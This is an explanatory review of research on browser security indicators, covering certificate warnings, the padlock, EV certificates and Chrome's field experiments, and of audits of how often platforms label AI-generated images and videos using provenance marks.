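### Certificate warnings and repetition

Certificate warnings are hard to miss, so the question is whether people stop when they see one. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 400 internet users about these warnings, then tested five designs on 100 people in a laboratory. Three designs came from existing browsers, and the researchers wrote the other two. In one of their own designs, users first said what kind of site they were trying to reach, so that the browser could respond more strongly if it was a bank.

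Participants in Sunshine and colleagues' study saw certificate warnings while trying to reach a bank and a library catalogue. The new designs stopped more people overall than the existing ones, but many participants continued regardless of which warning they saw. The researchers recommended that browsers block dangerous connections and stop showing warnings in harmless situations, rather than rely mainly on better wording. Stopping the unnecessary warnings would also address the false alarms that, in Herley's view, made it reasonable to ignore certificate warnings.

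People in a laboratory session typically see a warning once or twice, but in ordinary use they may see the same one hundreds of times. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, studied the effect of this repetition using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell much less with a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. A separate experiment that tracked mouse movements also found less habituation to the polymorphic design.

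The brain does less work on familiar images even when it still recognises them, so weaker activity in visual areas doesn't prove that people are ignoring a warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They first recorded brain activity and eye movements together over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days, and varying the warning's appearance slowed the decline. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed phone apps. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but those who saw the changing design continued to heed them at a much higher rate.

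This is good evidence that habituation affects what people do as well as what they look at. Three weeks is short compared with the years people spend seeing a browser's warnings or a platform's labels, so these experiments don't show whether users would eventually get used to the variation too.

### What people think the padlock means

About fifteen years after the first bank experiments, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users about the padlock for *It builds trust with the customers*. All three worked at Google, which had announced in 2018 that it planned to remove the padlock eventually. By the time of the survey most websites were encrypted, so a missing padlock was much more unusual than in 2007.

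Respondents could choose several meanings for the padlock from a list. Only 11% chose just the correct answer, a secure connection. Another 59% chose it along with other meanings, and 30% didn't choose it at all. The researchers counted both of these groups, 89% of respondents, as having misconceptions. That count is strict, because it includes people who knew what the padlock meant but also ticked "the website is secure", which some may have understood loosely. Still, 51% of all respondents thought the padlock meant that it was safe to enter data on the site, and a phishing site with a padlock could exploit that belief.

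Before answering the question about meaning, each respondent looked at a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. The researchers randomly varied whether the address bar showed a padlock, a neutral icon of two sliders, or no icon. They asked respondents whether they would probably continue with an order and how they had judged the shop's trustworthiness.

| Icon | Would continue | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, if they mentioned it | Would continue, if they did not |
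|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 63% |
| Sliders | 53% | 23% | 21% | about 63% |
| None | 50% | 26% | 17% | 61% |

(The last figure in the "Sliders" row follows from the other three.)

Most people talked about the shop's appearance or content and never mentioned the padlock. About six in ten of them would have continued, whatever the address bar contained. Nearly all the variation in whether people would continue was among those who mentioned the padlock. Fewer people mentioned its absence than its presence, as expected if missing signs are hard to notice, but most of those who mentioned its absence would have abandoned the order.

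Removing the padlock lowered the share of people willing to continue by 24 percentage points (with a margin of error of about five points), which complicates the claim that nobody uses it. Because people were randomly assigned, the drop can't be explained by warier people happening to see the shop without the padlock. The comparison between people who mentioned the padlock and people who didn't was not randomized, and someone who already disliked the shop may have cited the missing padlock because it seemed a respectable reason.

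The results of the bank experiment and the survey are compatible. Schechter and colleagues' participants had a task to finish at a bank they already used and no particular reason to assess its website, while the survey respondents were asked to assess a shop they had never seen. Some people, like the 11 in Sobey's study who looked for security signs at every shop, evidently do look at the padlock when they consider whether an unfamiliar site is trustworthy, but most online tasks don't prompt people to consider this.

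People who use the padlock are not necessarily safer. Among respondents who mentioned it when it was displayed, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Removing the padlock might therefore protect some people from misplaced confidence, but honest shops could lose customers, though that loss might be avoidable. When von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed respondents the browser's information panel, which stated in words that the connection was secure, 78% of those who had remarked on the missing padlock said they would continue.

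### How the methods bias the results

Dhamija and Jackson both told participants to look for fake websites. That makes people more attentive than they would be at home, so the two experiments probably overstate how much browser security indicators help. This bias makes their disappointing results more convincing.

Role-playing has the opposite effect: it exaggerates how readily people ignore danger, because a participant who gives away an invented doctor's password loses nothing. In the bank study, 63% of all role-players logged in after the full-page warning, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. Across all the steps, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. It was not significant when the researchers compared account holders only with the role-players who had read nothing about security, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

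Experiments can distort people's behavior even when they use their real accounts. In *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators* (2007), Patrick, who later worked on the eye-tracking study with Sobey, argued that the bank experiment overstated how often people ignore the signs. Participants wanted to please the researchers and finish the tasks, and people in experiments tend to obey anyone who seems to be in authority. The danger signs also became more serious gradually, which makes it easier to continue than if the worst one came first. Three people had refused to sign the consent form over privacy concerns, and five more had said they couldn't remember their login details, which Patrick suspected was sometimes an excuse.

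The exclusions can't explain the main result. Even if all eight had been in the group using their own accounts, and all had refused to log in without the padlock, 27 of 35 people (77%) would still have entered their passwords. A colleague of Dhamija's replied to Patrick that worrying about privacy in a study is not the same as checking for security signs. The wish to please the researchers is a more serious problem, since it could have affected everyone. Patrick suggested hiding the login inside a larger task, such as drawing up an investment plan. Schechter and colleagues noted that participants may have felt safer at a university than elsewhere, which would also have made them less careful. On the other hand, participants who guessed that the study was about security may have been more careful than usual, and real customers with a bill due have a stronger reason to log in.

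Small samples make null results weak evidence, though they don't bias results in a particular direction. The EV experiment had nine people in each group, so even a gap between nine correct answers and five would not have been statistically significant. Jackson and colleagues could have detected only a very large benefit from the badge. Their finding that untrained users didn't mention the green bar is more informative than the comparison of scores, and the eye-tracking results from Firefox support it.

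The padlock survey had many participants, but it measured what people said they would do. It also asked them about trust before they decided, which probably made them think about the padlock more than they would while shopping. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues acknowledge this and add that people who actually want to buy something may be more willing to continue without the padlock. Both effects would make the 24-point drop an overestimate of lost sales.

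Data from ordinary browsing give a rough check on the laboratory figures for warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to real users. People continued past a third of Firefox's certificate warnings and about two-thirds of Chrome's. The Firefox figure is close to the 36% of account holders who continued in the bank study, but this may be partly luck, since many of the warnings in ordinary browsing were false alarms and the bank study simulated an attack. The gap between the two browsers is also about as large as the gap between role-players and account holders, so a laboratory result for one browser's warning is a poor guide to how people will respond to another's.

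## Browser field experiments and the removal of the padlock

Unlike a laboratory, a browser maker can change the address bar for a random sample of its users, leave it alone for another, and compare what the two groups do at their own banks with their own money. Google tested certificate warnings this way in 2014 and the Extended Validation badge in 2019.

### Hiding the EV badge from real users

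In January 2019, Google's Chrome browser hid the EV badge from a randomly chosen 1% of the people using its standard version. On sites with EV certificates, these users still saw a padlock but no company name. Another randomly chosen 1% kept the badge. Each group contained millions of browsers. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) compared what the two groups did on EV sites over two weeks. All the researchers worked at Google.

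If people used the badge to decide whether to trust a site, we would expect some of those who no longer saw it to have left sooner or withheld their card details.

| On sites with EV certificates | With badge | Without badge | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page load | 43.45% | 43.49% | −0.30 to +0.37 points |
| Card suggestions accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% | −1.21 to +1.99 points |
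| Pages left by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% | −0.15 to +0.03 points |
| Downloads started, per page load | 3.77% | 3.44% | −1.05 to +0.38 points |
| Time on page | 2,610 seconds | 2,622 seconds | −156 to +180 seconds |
| Page Info panel opened, per page load | 0.25% | 0.02% | −0.24 to −0.22 points |

(The times come from two weeks in May, because a bug spoiled the January figures.)

Form submissions showed no detectable change, and the interval excludes a fall of more than 0.3 percentage points, which is less than 1% of the forms people submitted. But Chrome counted every kind of form, including search boxes, so a change confined to password forms would have been diluted in the total. The result for downloads is much less precise, with an interval that includes a fall of more than a quarter.

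Only the last row shows a clear effect. People opened Page Info, the panel that appears when someone clicks the badge or the padlock, about twelve times as often when the badge was there. But among people who opened it, 1.26% of those with the badge went on to change a site's permissions, compared with 10.78% of those without. Per page load, the two groups changed permissions about equally often. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the badge was large enough to attract accidental clicks, or that people were curious about it but didn't use it to make decisions. Even with the badge, fewer than 5% of users opened the panel during the two weeks.

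Averages over all EV sites could hide an effect on a few of them, so Thompson and colleagues also compared three measures on each of the 20 most popular EV sites, using data from users who had agreed to share their browsing history with Google. About three of the 60 comparisons should look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone, and six did. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, only one site still showed a significant difference. Its users averaged 18.57 page loads with the badge and 14.31 without it.

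That is a fall of 23%, which would matter to the site's owner. The researchers couldn't adjust for how much each person browsed overall, so the fall may have occurred because one group happened to browse less everywhere. But five of the six differences were falls in page loads, and chance alone should have produced only about one significant result among the 20 comparisons of that measure. The badge may have mattered to some sites' customers, even though it didn't change behaviour on average.

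### Attacks the experiment left out

The experiment hid the badge on genuine sites, which imitated one kind of attack, where a fraudster copies a site perfectly and puts it at an address that looks right. Thompson and colleagues point out that a badge might help more against a clumsier attack. Someone on a fake PayPal page with an obviously wrong address might notice that the badge was missing, read the address and leave. Chrome's counters also couldn't detect subtler caution, such as typing a throwaway password.

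People who reach their usual bank by their usual route also have good reasons to trust it, and carrying on without the badge was the right decision for everyone in this experiment. The null result shows that a missing badge rarely alarms people who have no other cause for suspicion, but it doesn't show what they would do if something else had made them suspicious.

A fraudster might also obtain their own badge. Two companies can have the same name if they register in different places, so Chrome's badge included a country code. To test whether people would notice a wrong code, Thompson and colleagues showed a PayPal login page to 592 Americans and an HSBC page to 650 Britons. The page showed the correct code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. Between 79% and 93% of people felt comfortable logging in, depending on the country and the version. The differences between versions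 were not significant. No more than 8% of Americans and 5% of Britons remarked on the code in any version. One person noticed the "MX" and decided that "it seems legit". Only about 1% of people gave the EV badge as a reason for feeling comfortable, whereas 16% to 35% mentioned the padlock or "https".

In a second survey, of 595 people, Thompson and colleagues compared two designs from Apple's Safari browser. One showed the company's name, and the other showed the web address in green. Respondents were again about equally comfortable logging in with either design. The survey didn't include a design with neither feature, so the results don't show whether the green text had any effect.

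The web address also shows who owns a site, but people have to know which part of it to read. In a third survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a copy of Google's sign-in page. The address began with Google's name but belonged to TinyURL, a link-shortening service. When asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google and 13% answered TinyURL. Six new address formats that used colour and spacing to emphasise the real owner did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in. Slightly more people expressed doubts when the browser showed only the owner's part of the address, and the researchers accept that a larger survey might find small differences.

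People may not know they need help identifying a site. In *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that users were confident they could identify a site from its address but were still vulnerable to tricks that disguise it.

### The dispute over EV certificates

Google announced on 8 August 2019 that Chrome would move the company name from the address bar to the Page Info panel. O'Brien (2019) gives the reasons in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*. Mozilla announced the same change for Firefox four days later. The companies that sell certificates objected, and their trade group, then called the CA Security Council and now the PKI Consortium, made the case in *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019).

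The best evidence for extended validation (EV) certificates was that phishing sites rarely had them. A study from RWTH Aachen University found them on 0.4% of the phishing sites that had certificates and on 7% of the harmless ones. Another count found none on 3,494 encrypted phishing sites in February 2019.

By the odds formula, seeing a badge should therefore have cut the odds that a site was a phishing site to about a seventeenth of their previous value. But someone on a phishing site would almost always see no badge, and a missing badge should have raised the odds by only 7%, because about 99.6% of phishing sites and 93% of harmless ones lacked one. A customer who knew that their own bank always had a badge could learn much more from its absence, but would have to remember this at every login.

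The council compared the EV badge to a seat belt, whose absence people notice because they expect to feel it. People expect a seat belt because nearly every car has one, but most honest websites had no EV badge, so its absence was normal. Mozilla's *Improved Security and Privacy Indicators in Firefox 70* (2019) similarly listed the need for users to notice when the badge was missing among its biggest drawbacks.

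The council also argued that users differ, and that helping some of them is better than helping none. It said that people who ignore the badge on an ordinary day become very alert when something looks wrong. This is the strongest reply to the field experiment, which left out that situation, but the council offered no test of it. The council also pointed out that browsers' phishing filters were imperfect, since Google's caught about 79% of phishing sites at first and 95% only after two days, by which time most had closed. It proposed a simpler badge, with a green padlock for sites with a verified owner and a black one for the rest, and pop-up messages to explain it for a few months. That might have been easier to understand, although the help file in Jackson's small experiment had made people more likely to accept fake pages.

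Meanwhile, two researchers had obtained genuine EV certificates with misleading names, as Thompson and colleagues describe. James Burton registered a company called "Identity Verified" so that a browser would show those words beside the address. Ian Carroll registered a "Stripe, Inc" in a different American state from the well-known payments company. Since both companies were in the United States, the country code couldn't distinguish them either. Carroll paid $100 to register the company and $77 for the certificate, according to Hunt's *Extended validation certificates are really really dead*. A bank's name is worth far more than $177 to a fraudster, so a badge at that price falls far short of Spence's condition that a signal must cost bad senders more than it is worth to them.

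Certificate sellers responded that they would revoke the certificate after the first fraud and put the company on a shared blacklist, so a criminal would need a new company for every campaign. The added cost may be one reason phishers avoided EV certificates. Another possible reason is that hardly anyone looked at the badge, so faking it wasn't worth even $177. The low phishing figures fit both explanations. If the second is right, a badge that people trusted more would have attracted more fraud.

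Hofmann (2019) announced the change in Firefox in *Intent to Ship*, writing that researchers had shown 18 months earlier that different companies could have the same name, and that no fix had appeared since. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, gave several reasons for the change. Users did not withhold passwords or card numbers when the badge was missing, the badge took up space, and it could display confusing names. For instance, the badge for the budgeting site Mint named its parent company, Intuit. But the project conceded that no single study had proved the badge useless or impossible to improve.

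Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the council's members sold EV certificates and Google was judging the design of its own browser. The sellers were not united, though. DigiCert supported EV certificates but left the council because, according to its *Notice of Withdrawal from the CA Security Council*, it considered the group insufficiently transparent and disagreed with the group's focus on phishing.

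The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. EV certificates were rare on phishing sites, as the sellers said. But buying one did not stop a fraudster from copying the company's site and using an ordinary certificate for the copy, a point the security company Duo quotes from Hunt. The badge could prevent that fraud only if customers acted differently when it was missing, and the best available measurement suggested that they didn't.

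### Warnings that stop people

Thompson and colleagues recommended that browser makers focus on active warnings about suspicious sites. They had good reason, because active warnings had done much better in ordinary browsing. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt collected Firefox and Chrome data on malware, phishing and certificate warnings. The table shows how often people continued past each kind.

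| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings stopped people at least three-quarters of the time. These warnings were almost always correct because the browsers based them on a list of known dangerous sites that had very few mistakes. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, and people obeyed them less in both browsers, as expected from Herley's economic argument. The two kinds of warning also differed in wording and appearance, so accuracy may not explain the whole gap.

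The rate at which Chrome users clicked through malware warnings varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's barely changed. When a respectable site loaded an advertisement from a dangerous one, which was common, Chrome covered the whole page with a warning and Firefox silently blocked the advertisement. Akhawe and Felt think Chrome's users disbelieved warnings about sites they knew. Cranor recommends first considering protections like Firefox's, which don't ask users to decide anything.

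The difference between 33% and 70% for certificate warnings is harder to explain. The number of clicks needed to continue, three in Firefox and one in Chrome, may explain little of it. In Firefox, 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third, and Chrome's two-click malware warning stopped fewer people than Firefox's one-click version. Chrome also blocked access to some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed. Its rate excluded those cases, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

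Unlike Chrome, Firefox also stored a user's decision to continue past a warning. Because the rates count warnings rather than people, this alone may explain part of the difference between the browsers. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. Chrome shows ten warnings and the person ignores nine, or 90%. Firefox shows two and the same person ignores one, or 50%. The Firefox certificate figure also rests on only about 11,000 warnings, all from people testing early versions of the browser.

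Google later put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome to isolate the effect of its design. The share of certificate warnings that people obeyed rose from about 30% to 44%, so the design evidently explained part of the gap between the two browsers, but less than half.

### How Chrome made more people turn back

In 2014, Google rewrote and redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (*Improving SSL Warnings*) wanted people to understand the warning or, failing that, at least to turn back. They set up the experiment to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the design. For a month, Chrome randomly showed one of four versions to a small share of people using its early releases.

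| Text | Design | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The old warning said that the server had "presented a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted". The new one was headed "Your connection is not private" and said that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details. It required about a sixth-grade American reading level, down from eleventh grade. The share of people who turned back was 1.2 percentage points higher with the new text, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

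The new design added another 26 points. In the old one, the buttons for leaving and continuing looked equally important. The new design had one bright blue button, which took people back to safety. To continue, they had to click "Advanced" and then a grey text link that appeared underneath. Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", because even someone who reads nothing can see which choice the browser recommends. Yellow did worse than grey, although Felt and colleagues had expected it to work better as a warning.

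Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. In the last month of the old warning, people turned back from 37% of about 25 million warnings. That share rose to 62% after the release and was still 61% several months later. This is some evidence against a novelty effect, although most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month and had little chance to get used to the new version.

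Understanding improved much less. Felt and colleagues tested the text separately, in one-question surveys with 7,537 responses. One question asked whether people who ignored the warning while checking their email risked a hacker reading the email or their computer getting malware. Only 37.7% chose the correct answer, the hacker, after reading Chrome's old text, and 49.2% did after reading the new one, about what random guessing would produce. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, 18% gave the right answer, bank statements, and most people thought everything on the list was at risk.

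The words that slightly improved understanding therefore had almost no effect on behaviour, and the buttons that changed behaviour explained nothing.

Whether more compliance is an improvement depends on how many of the warnings were right. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell real attacks from false alarms, so they don't know whether people turned back more often when the attack was real. A bright blue button steers people away from a badly configured library website as firmly as from an attacker. Turning back by mistake usually does little harm, and the researchers found no complaints from users who couldn't work out how to continue.

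### From padlock to permission prompt

As more websites adopted encryption, the padlock marked something increasingly ordinary. The share of Chrome page loads that were encrypted rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Chrome's designers gradually stopped marking encrypted pages and began marking unencrypted ones. In their conference slides on the EV experiment, Thompson and colleagues compared marking encrypted pages to an "engine OK" light in a car, and marking unencrypted pages to a "check engine" light.

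| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Chrome marks unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they ask for passwords or card numbers |
| July 2018 | Chrome 68 extends "Not secure" to all unencrypted pages |
| September 2018 | Chrome 69 drops the word "Secure" from encrypted pages and keeps the padlock; Safari 12 drops the company name |
| 10 September 2019 | Chrome 77 moves the EV company name into the Page Info panel |
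| 22 October 2019 | Firefox 70 moves it too, and turns its green padlock grey |
| September 2023 | Chrome 117 replaces the padlock with a neutral icon of two sliders |
| October 2026 | Chrome asks all users by default before opening an unencrypted public site |

Few people seem to have noticed when Firefox removed the badge. On the day of the removal, Walsh (2019), in *Firefox removes UI for site identity*, complained to Mozilla that the release notes didn't mention it. Walsh thought users deserved to be told, but accepted that the "vast majority" hadn't known the badge was there.

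The null result in the EV experiment doesn't show what removing the padlock would do, because both groups kept it. In von Zezschwitz's survey, people were less willing to order from an unfamiliar shop without a padlock. The main argument for replacing the padlock was that people who looked at it took it as a sign of an honest site.

"Not secure" was also a passive indicator, and Google eventually decided that it wasn't enough. Chrome had offered an optional warning before unencrypted sites since 2022, and in October 2025 Google said it would turn the warning on for everyone a year later. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the warning was now on by default for all users. It gave three reasons why the older label fell short: people may not notice it; it never appears when an unencrypted address instantly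 forwards the browser to an encrypted one, though an attacker can interfere at that moment; and it appears only after the browser has made the unsafe connection.

The new warning interrupts users, so Google had to keep it rare. About 1 in 50 page loads was still unencrypted, and if Chrome had warned about each one, people would have learned to click through. Chrome therefore exempts private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, which an attacker can reach only from the same local network. It also remembers which sites a user has allowed. In early data from the rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*).

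Those figures measure how often Chrome interrupts people, not how many turn back or how many of those were in danger. Many will continue, and usually they will be right to, since most unencrypted sites are not under attack at any given moment. To keep the warning rare, Chrome doesn't ask again about a site that the user has already allowed and visits at least once every two weeks, so an attacker who starts tampering with that connection later will trigger no new warning.

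## Audits of how often AI labels and provenance marks appear

Google controlled Chrome's address bar, so it could put a padlock on every encrypted page. An AI label appears only if several companies cooperate, or if the person posting the content volunteers that it was made with AI. Auditors have therefore started by checking whether the label is present, the first of the five steps from sign to action.

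### From the AI tool to the viewer's screen

The main standard for signed metadata is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Combining C2PA's account of the standard with what platforms do, a mark reaches a viewer like this:

1. An AI tool makes an image and writes a record of how it was made. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the image that no longer matches if anyone alters the image.
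2. The tool signs the record with a secret key and usually stores it inside the file.
3. Someone uploads the file to a platform, perhaps after editing it.
4. The platform looks for the record and checks the signature and the hash.
5. The platform decides whether to show a label, how to word it and where to put it.

The process can fail at any of these steps. Some tools write no record. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's record, and many platforms discard records when they process uploads. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told the publication Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying it to users.

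A watermark is harder to lose than a provenance record attached to a file because it is in the pixels or the sound, but only the right detector can find it. Google's SynthID watermark, for example, needs Google's detector. C2PA's "durable credentials" combine the record with a watermark or a digital fingerprint of the image. If someone removes the record from the file, software can use the watermark or fingerprint to find a copy of the record stored online.

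Some tools use simpler metadata without C2PA's signature. Meta AI, for instance, fills in a standard field called Digital Source Type, according to IPTC, the press standards body that maintains the field.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the file and its record haven't changed since signing, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The signer is normally software or a device. The core standard doesn't cover the identity of the person using it, although extensions can.

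A provenance signature doesn't show that a picture is true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged event, and an AI image can have a valid credential recording that AI made it. The browser padlock had a similar limit, since it showed that the connection was encrypted but not that the site was honest.

The record can also be incomplete. If someone crops a photograph in software that doesn't support the standard, the crop isn't recorded. If they then open the photograph in software that does, the new signer implicitly vouches for the cropped version, and a viewer who sees a valid credential is relying on that last signer.

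### Labels on posts found by searching

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026 to measure how often labels appear. Fifteen of their search terms were about subjects where deception could do harm, such as "war", "putin" and "migrants", and five others were about AI itself, such as "aigenerated".

Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the risk terms and 100 from the AI terms. They counted a post as a deepfake if it looked like a genuine recording, showed something that exists or plausibly could, and might mislead a casual viewer with little digital experience. This definition covers much more than fake videos of real people.

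They found 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the posts from the risk terms. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had an AI label, and because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 48%. The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count includes labels that creators added with the platform's own tool. Unless every label was automatic, the platforms themselves detected fewer than 14 of the 43.

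The 59 deepfakes with view counts, including some from the AI terms, had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few had very large audiences. These figures probably overstate the audience of a typical deepfake, because the researchers collected posts that the platforms were recommending.

On individual platforms, between 20% and 50% of the deepfakes and other AI content found with the risk terms had labels. There were roughly 11 deepfakes per platform, too few to rank the platforms. Labels were more common on posts found with the AI terms. People who write "AI" in a caption may also be more willing to add a label and less likely to remove the metadata.

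Rijsbosch and colleagues also counted labels in the full set of posts.

| | Risk-term posts with a label | AI-term posts with a label | Labels visible on the post | Labels added by creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% | 42% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% | 37% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% | Unknown |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% | Unknown |

Nobody checked how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-made, so the first two columns don't show what share of AI-made posts were labeled. X's 1% could mean that X misses more AI content or that its users post less of it. The third column matters for whether anyone notices a label. On Instagram, 40% of labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

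Five posts in the annotated sample had an AI label, but the researchers couldn't confirm that they were AI-made. Either the platform or the creator had labelled them wrongly, or the fakes were too convincing for specialists to identify even after long inspection. The audit therefore can't give a rate of false labels. It also probably missed some of the best deepfakes, since the researchers counted posts as AI-made only if they showed clear visual signs. If creators of convincing fakes are more careful to remove metadata, the true coverage is below 33%.

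### Test uploads from ten AI tools

Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested what platforms do when the signals are intact. On 21 September 2026, they asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image or video of a person walking down the street. They uploaded the resulting 17 files to every platform that accepted them, 59 uploads in all, and checked for a label 24 hours later.

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The paper's abstract describes all these uploads as carrying standard provenance signals, but two files from the company Luma had only a visible watermark. Without Luma's seven uploads, the figure is 34 of 52, or 65%. The platforms did not label the other 18, although the researchers could read the files' origin with free tools.

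All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. TikTok did not label the two OpenAI files or the one from Runway, although all three had Content Credentials that passed verification and TikTok lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses. X labelled the files from its own Grok model but none from Meta AI, CapCut or Adobe. The Chinese tool Kling AI used a different metadata tag, and the platforms labelled only one of the seven uploads of its files. Because the researchers tested at most one image and one video per tool, from a single account, some of these failures may have been temporary faults.

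They then downloaded their posts. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors look for had survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves a labelled Instagram video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may have no metadata to read. It could still check for a watermark if the AI tool added one and the platform has the detector.

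When a platform detects no signal that a post is AI-generated, a label depends on the person posting or on a human reviewer. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page presented an AI-generated video of destroyed buildings as live footage from Haifa, and it received more than 700,000 views. At the time, Meta could automatically label only still images, and the poster disclosed nothing. Six users reported the video, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, ruled in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label.

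Meta reserves that label, a harm label, for content likely to deceive the public on an important matter. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply it, after a human review. They looked at this video only after the Board had taken up the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

### Why earlier audits got different rates

In June 2025, the research group AI Forensics ran a similar search for *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), examining the top 30 results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. About half of the AI posts on TikTok had a label or some other disclosure, compared with 3 out of 13 on Instagram.

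The two audits counted different things, so their figures of a half and a third don't show that coverage fell by 2026. Stanusch and colleagues counted any AI imagery, including cartoons, and accepted a hashtag in the caption as disclosure on TikTok. Rijsbosch and colleagues' 33% covers only deepfakes from the risk terms and doesn't count disclosures in captions. Their figure rises to 58% when they include all the AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in their sample, including those from the AI terms, and accept visible watermarks as well as labels.

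Measured label rates depend just as much on which posts are sampled. In the second of Stanusch and colleagues' two TikTok collections, 62% of the AI posts in the Spanish results had TikTok's label, compared with 6% in the Polish results. A label or disclosure appeared on 17% of posts that mixed AI and real footage and on 53% of wholly AI-made posts.

The share of TikTok labels added by creators fell too much for these differences to explain easily. In 2025, creators had added all but one of the TikTok labels that Stanusch and colleagues found. In 2026, creators had added only 37% of TikTok's labels, so the platform was adding a much larger share.

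Other auditors uploaded content themselves. In October 2025 Indicator reported that five platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI posts, or 33%. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Share of test uploads labelled | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
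| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two tests used different mixes of AI tools, which could explain some of the apparent improvement. But Instagram probably did improve, because in September it labelled all five files from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used. This isn't certain, since Indicator found that whether a file was labelled also depended on the device used to upload it.

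Progress was uneven. In March YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's summary of the Indicator audit, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video in the test. The researchers had made that video with OpenAI's tool for developers, which may leave different signals from other ways of using the same model.

Upload tests measure whether a platform acts on signals that nobody has tried to remove. Searches also reflect what creators and tools do, since some creators disclose voluntarily, others remove the signals, and some tools never add them. Upload tests should therefore give higher rates for automatic labelling. Neither method measures the share of all AI content on a platform that has a label.

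### What a missing label should tell a viewer

C2PA's explainer asks whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials and answers, "Maybe." The same question about missing AI labels has a more exact answer if the coverage is known. When no authentic post has a label, the odds formula becomes

odds of a deepfake if there is no label = odds before × (1 − coverage)

If platforms label 33% of deepfakes, a missing label should cut the odds that a post is a deepfake by only a third. Suppose 500 of 1,000 realistic posts are deepfakes, and platforms label 165 of the deepfakes and none of the authentic posts. Of the 835 unlabelled posts, 335 are deepfakes, so a missing label lowers the probability that a post is a deepfake only from 50% to 40%.

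The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage. The first row uses the share of deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found among posts from their risk terms (43 out of 400).

| Share of deepfakes among all posts | If 33% are labelled | If 61% are labelled | If 95% are labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 40% | 28% | 4.8% |

An unlabelled post in the first row is probably authentic, mainly because most posts in that sample were. The absence of a label lowers the chance that a post isn't authentic only from 11% to 7.5%. The second row is closer to the situation of someone viewing a dramatic clip that already seems suspicious.

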